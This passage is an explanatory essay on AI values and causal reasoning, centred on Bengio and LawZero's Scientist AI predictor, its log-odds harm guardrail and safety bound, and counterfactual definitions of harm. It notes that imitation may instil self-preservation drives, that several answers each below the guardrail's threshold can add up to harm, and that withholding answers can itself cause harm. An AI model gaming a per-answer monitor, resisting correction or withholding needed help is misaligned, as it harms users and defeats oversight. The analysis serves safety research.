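Some philosophers argue that good reasoning constrains what an agent can want. Immanuel Kant held that a person who makes a promise while planning to break it follows a rule that would stop working if everyone adopted it, because nobody would believe promises any more. He therefore saw false promises as a failure of reason as well as of character. If Kant is right, a perfectly rational agent would not make them.

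But this kind of reasoning involves asking whether a rule could hold for everyone, and an AI could use a causal model to predict and plan superbly without ever considering that question. Bostrom similarly argues that even if moral facts would motivate every fully rational agent, an agent could be highly intelligent, as he defines intelligence, without being fully rational in that way.

The most practical reply to orthogonality is that engineers care about which values a system is likely to have, not just which are possible. A system that learns human concepts from human writing might pick up ordinary human decency along with them. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training a system to imitate people plausibly leads it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation too. They would therefore rather build an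 AI that doesn't imitate people.

### Acting well by other means

A lift door that reopens when it touches someone avoids hurting people without having any concept of harm. Its engineers had that concept, so the door needs only a sensor. This works because the door has one job and few ways to fail.

More capable systems can also behave well without closely matching human judgements of similarity. Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models choose actions directly in the morality task. Most averaged less than one immoral action, and the worst averaged about three. How closely a model's similarity judgements matched people's had a correlation of only 0.10 with its average reward. They attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences, and say that a harder task may be needed to reveal a difference.

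"Scientist AI", proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a much more ambitious alternative. Bengio leads the research at LawZero, the nonprofit developing it. According to LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, agency depends on what a system can do, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. LawZero wants to limit the first two while increasing the third.

The central component is a predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its design has four parts.

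1. Software sorts the training data into facts and reports of what someone said. A measurement counts as a fact. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes "this page claimed that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever the shape of the Earth.
2. The predictor learns to explain these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior over causal models after taking all the data into account. The intended prior favours models with short descriptions.
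3. A second network, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that could account for a record. When the record is a claim, the suggestions must include the possibility that the claim is true.
4. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. A guardrail in this code uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would increase the chance of a harmful event H.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of H if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it:

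$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{release}}{1 - p_{release}} - \log\frac{p_{withhold}}{1 - p_{withhold}}$$

If releasing the answer would raise the probability of H from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because its training neither rewards nor penalizes it for the effects of its answers. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction that a bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If engineers rewarded the forecaster for being right, they would be rewarding it for causing bank runs. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answer, but training never adjusts the predictor based on what happens after that answer is released. The design also bars engineers from choosing between versions of the predictor by how each performs after release, though they may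 add what happened to the data for a later predictor.

### The case that a dangerous predictor is unlikely

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They then group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training error, and prove that at every stage of training

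$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000. This limit holds in each band, so it also holds for the overall probability, which is a weighted average across the bands.

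Almost everything therefore depends on whether R and C are small. The full safety case rests on these assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are very rare at every level of training error.
- Training doesn't greatly increase their share.
- No part of training rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of its answers.
- Nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards harm.
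- A perfect predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe.

The last assumption isn't guaranteed to hold, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Five answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5. If their effects added up, they would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 7%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

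They describe this figure as illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. Neural networks generalise, so one that underestimates the danger of flattery in one conversation will probably do so in thousands. If 1% of predictors had this blind spot, and it caused all 10,000 mistakes, the figure would be 1%. Such a predictor would have no hidden goal, but its mistakes would be as consistent as if it had one. The design reserves a share of the training for questions about harm, which should make blind spots rarer, but only experiments could show by how much.

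Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They make this precise with a symmetry called consequence-invariance, under which swapping futures that are equally likely under the prior should make no difference to training. In a simplified version of their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with the symmetry can't push the marker at 0, and its push at 3 must be the opposite of its push at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from everywhere, because that would take a push to the right at all three points. It could still steer the marker back to 0, because the pushes needed on either side of 0 mirror each other. They acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't protect against a target like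 this.

They also say that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. LawZero (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

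*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online post, argues that the consequences of the proposal succeeding haven't been thought through, and that a Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The July 2026 paper partly answers this last objection by including the predictor's released answers among the variables that the predictor models.

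The first point is harder to answer. Companies want systems that act, and the people who build an agent around an honest predictor have to give it goals. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. It also describes what the software that separates facts from claims must do but gives no algorithm for it, so the argument doesn't yet apply to any existing system.

Scientist AI is designed to do without human drives, but even if it worked, it would still need human concepts. People have to describe the harmful event H in ordinary language, and the predictor has to interpret that description as they intend. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, given enough data. They reason that a distorted meaning of "harm" would fit badly with all the paraphrases, translations and contradictions in which the word appears. Their argument is plausible, but the design still has to meet the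 requirement of shared concepts that Rane and colleagues describe.

### Human errors come with human-like reasoning

People see causes that aren't there. Suppose 80 people take a remedy and 64 recover, while 20 people don't take it and 16 recover. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, so these figures are no evidence that the remedy works. But people tend to be impressed by the 64 who took it and recovered. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review experiments on this kind of mistake in *Illusions of Causality*.

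Hobbhahn and Seiler suggest that the tendency helped our ancestors survive, because missing a real cause was probably deadlier than imagining a false one. They give the example of election results, which commentators often attribute to a single cause. They worry that engineers will deliberately build the same tendency into AI, or that language models will absorb it from human writing. Powerful systems would then understand causes like political pundits instead of scientists. One commenter proposes that a system should keep several causal models of the same events, including some in which the events have no causal connection, and favour those that predict best.

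People also make errors even when they are told the correct causal graph. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 20% of nights independently of the rain, and either one wets the grass. If the grass is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. If you also learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability should fall back to 20%, because the sprinkler explains the wet grass. People often lower their estimate too little. They also tend to treat one cause as evidence for the other before they know whether the grass is wet, although the two are independent.

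Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared people with four language models on problems of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*. GPT-4o and Claude were often closer to the correct answers than people were, while the older GPT-3.5 did much worse. This is some evidence that models trained on human writing don't necessarily make human errors. However, the problems were small and every variable was named, whereas the pundit's mistakes come from choosing the wrong variables.

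An AI that works with people does need to know about these errors. A medical assistant should expect patients to overrate a remedy they took before recovering. But it can predict the mistake without making it, just as the kitchen robot can learn what the woman means by "meat" while keeping its own broader category for other purposes. The argument for shared concepts supports only the need for an accurate model of how people think, which is a weaker requirement than thinking the same way.

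### Harm, intention and blame

Some of the concepts a system would have to model, such as blame, are partly causal. Before blaming someone for an outcome, people usually ask whether it would have happened without that person. Lange and Kording connect credit and blame with the human abilities to reason counterfactually and to work out what others intend.

Intention has a similar structure. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient morphine, knowing it will relieve the pain and may shorten the patient's life. If she would still have given it had it posed no risk to life, but wouldn't have given it had it not relieved the pain, then she intended the relief and only foresaw the risk. Both parts of this test are counterfactuals about her decision, so a system that recorded only what she did and what followed couldn't apply it.

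Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give a mathematical account of harm in *Counterfactual Harm*. An action harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off under a default action. If a is the action, ā the default, y what happened and U its value to the person, the harm is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y'} P(Y_{\bar a} = y' \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\ U(y') - U(y)\}$$

where y′ runs over what might have happened under the default.

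One of their examples compares two treatments for a disease that half of all patients survive untreated. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, the second therefore harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody.

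A system that maximises survival would rate the two treatments equally. One that subtracts a penalty for harm would choose the first, as many doctors would. It needs counterfactual knowledge to do this, because a trial in which survival rose from 50% to 80% would be compatible with any level of harm from 0% to 20%.

The main difficulty is choosing the default against which to measure harm. Suppose half of patients with an infection survive untreated, 90% survive with a hospital's usual treatment, and a system decides to withhold that treatment. The system has harmed nobody compared with doing nothing, but it has harmed at least 40% of the patients compared with usual care. A causal model can supply both figures, but which comparison matters depends on what the hospital owed its patients.

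Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has the same difficulty, since its default is to withhold the answer. They say cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. If someone who has just eaten a wild mushroom asks whether it was poisonous, a system that stays silent would count as doing no harm.
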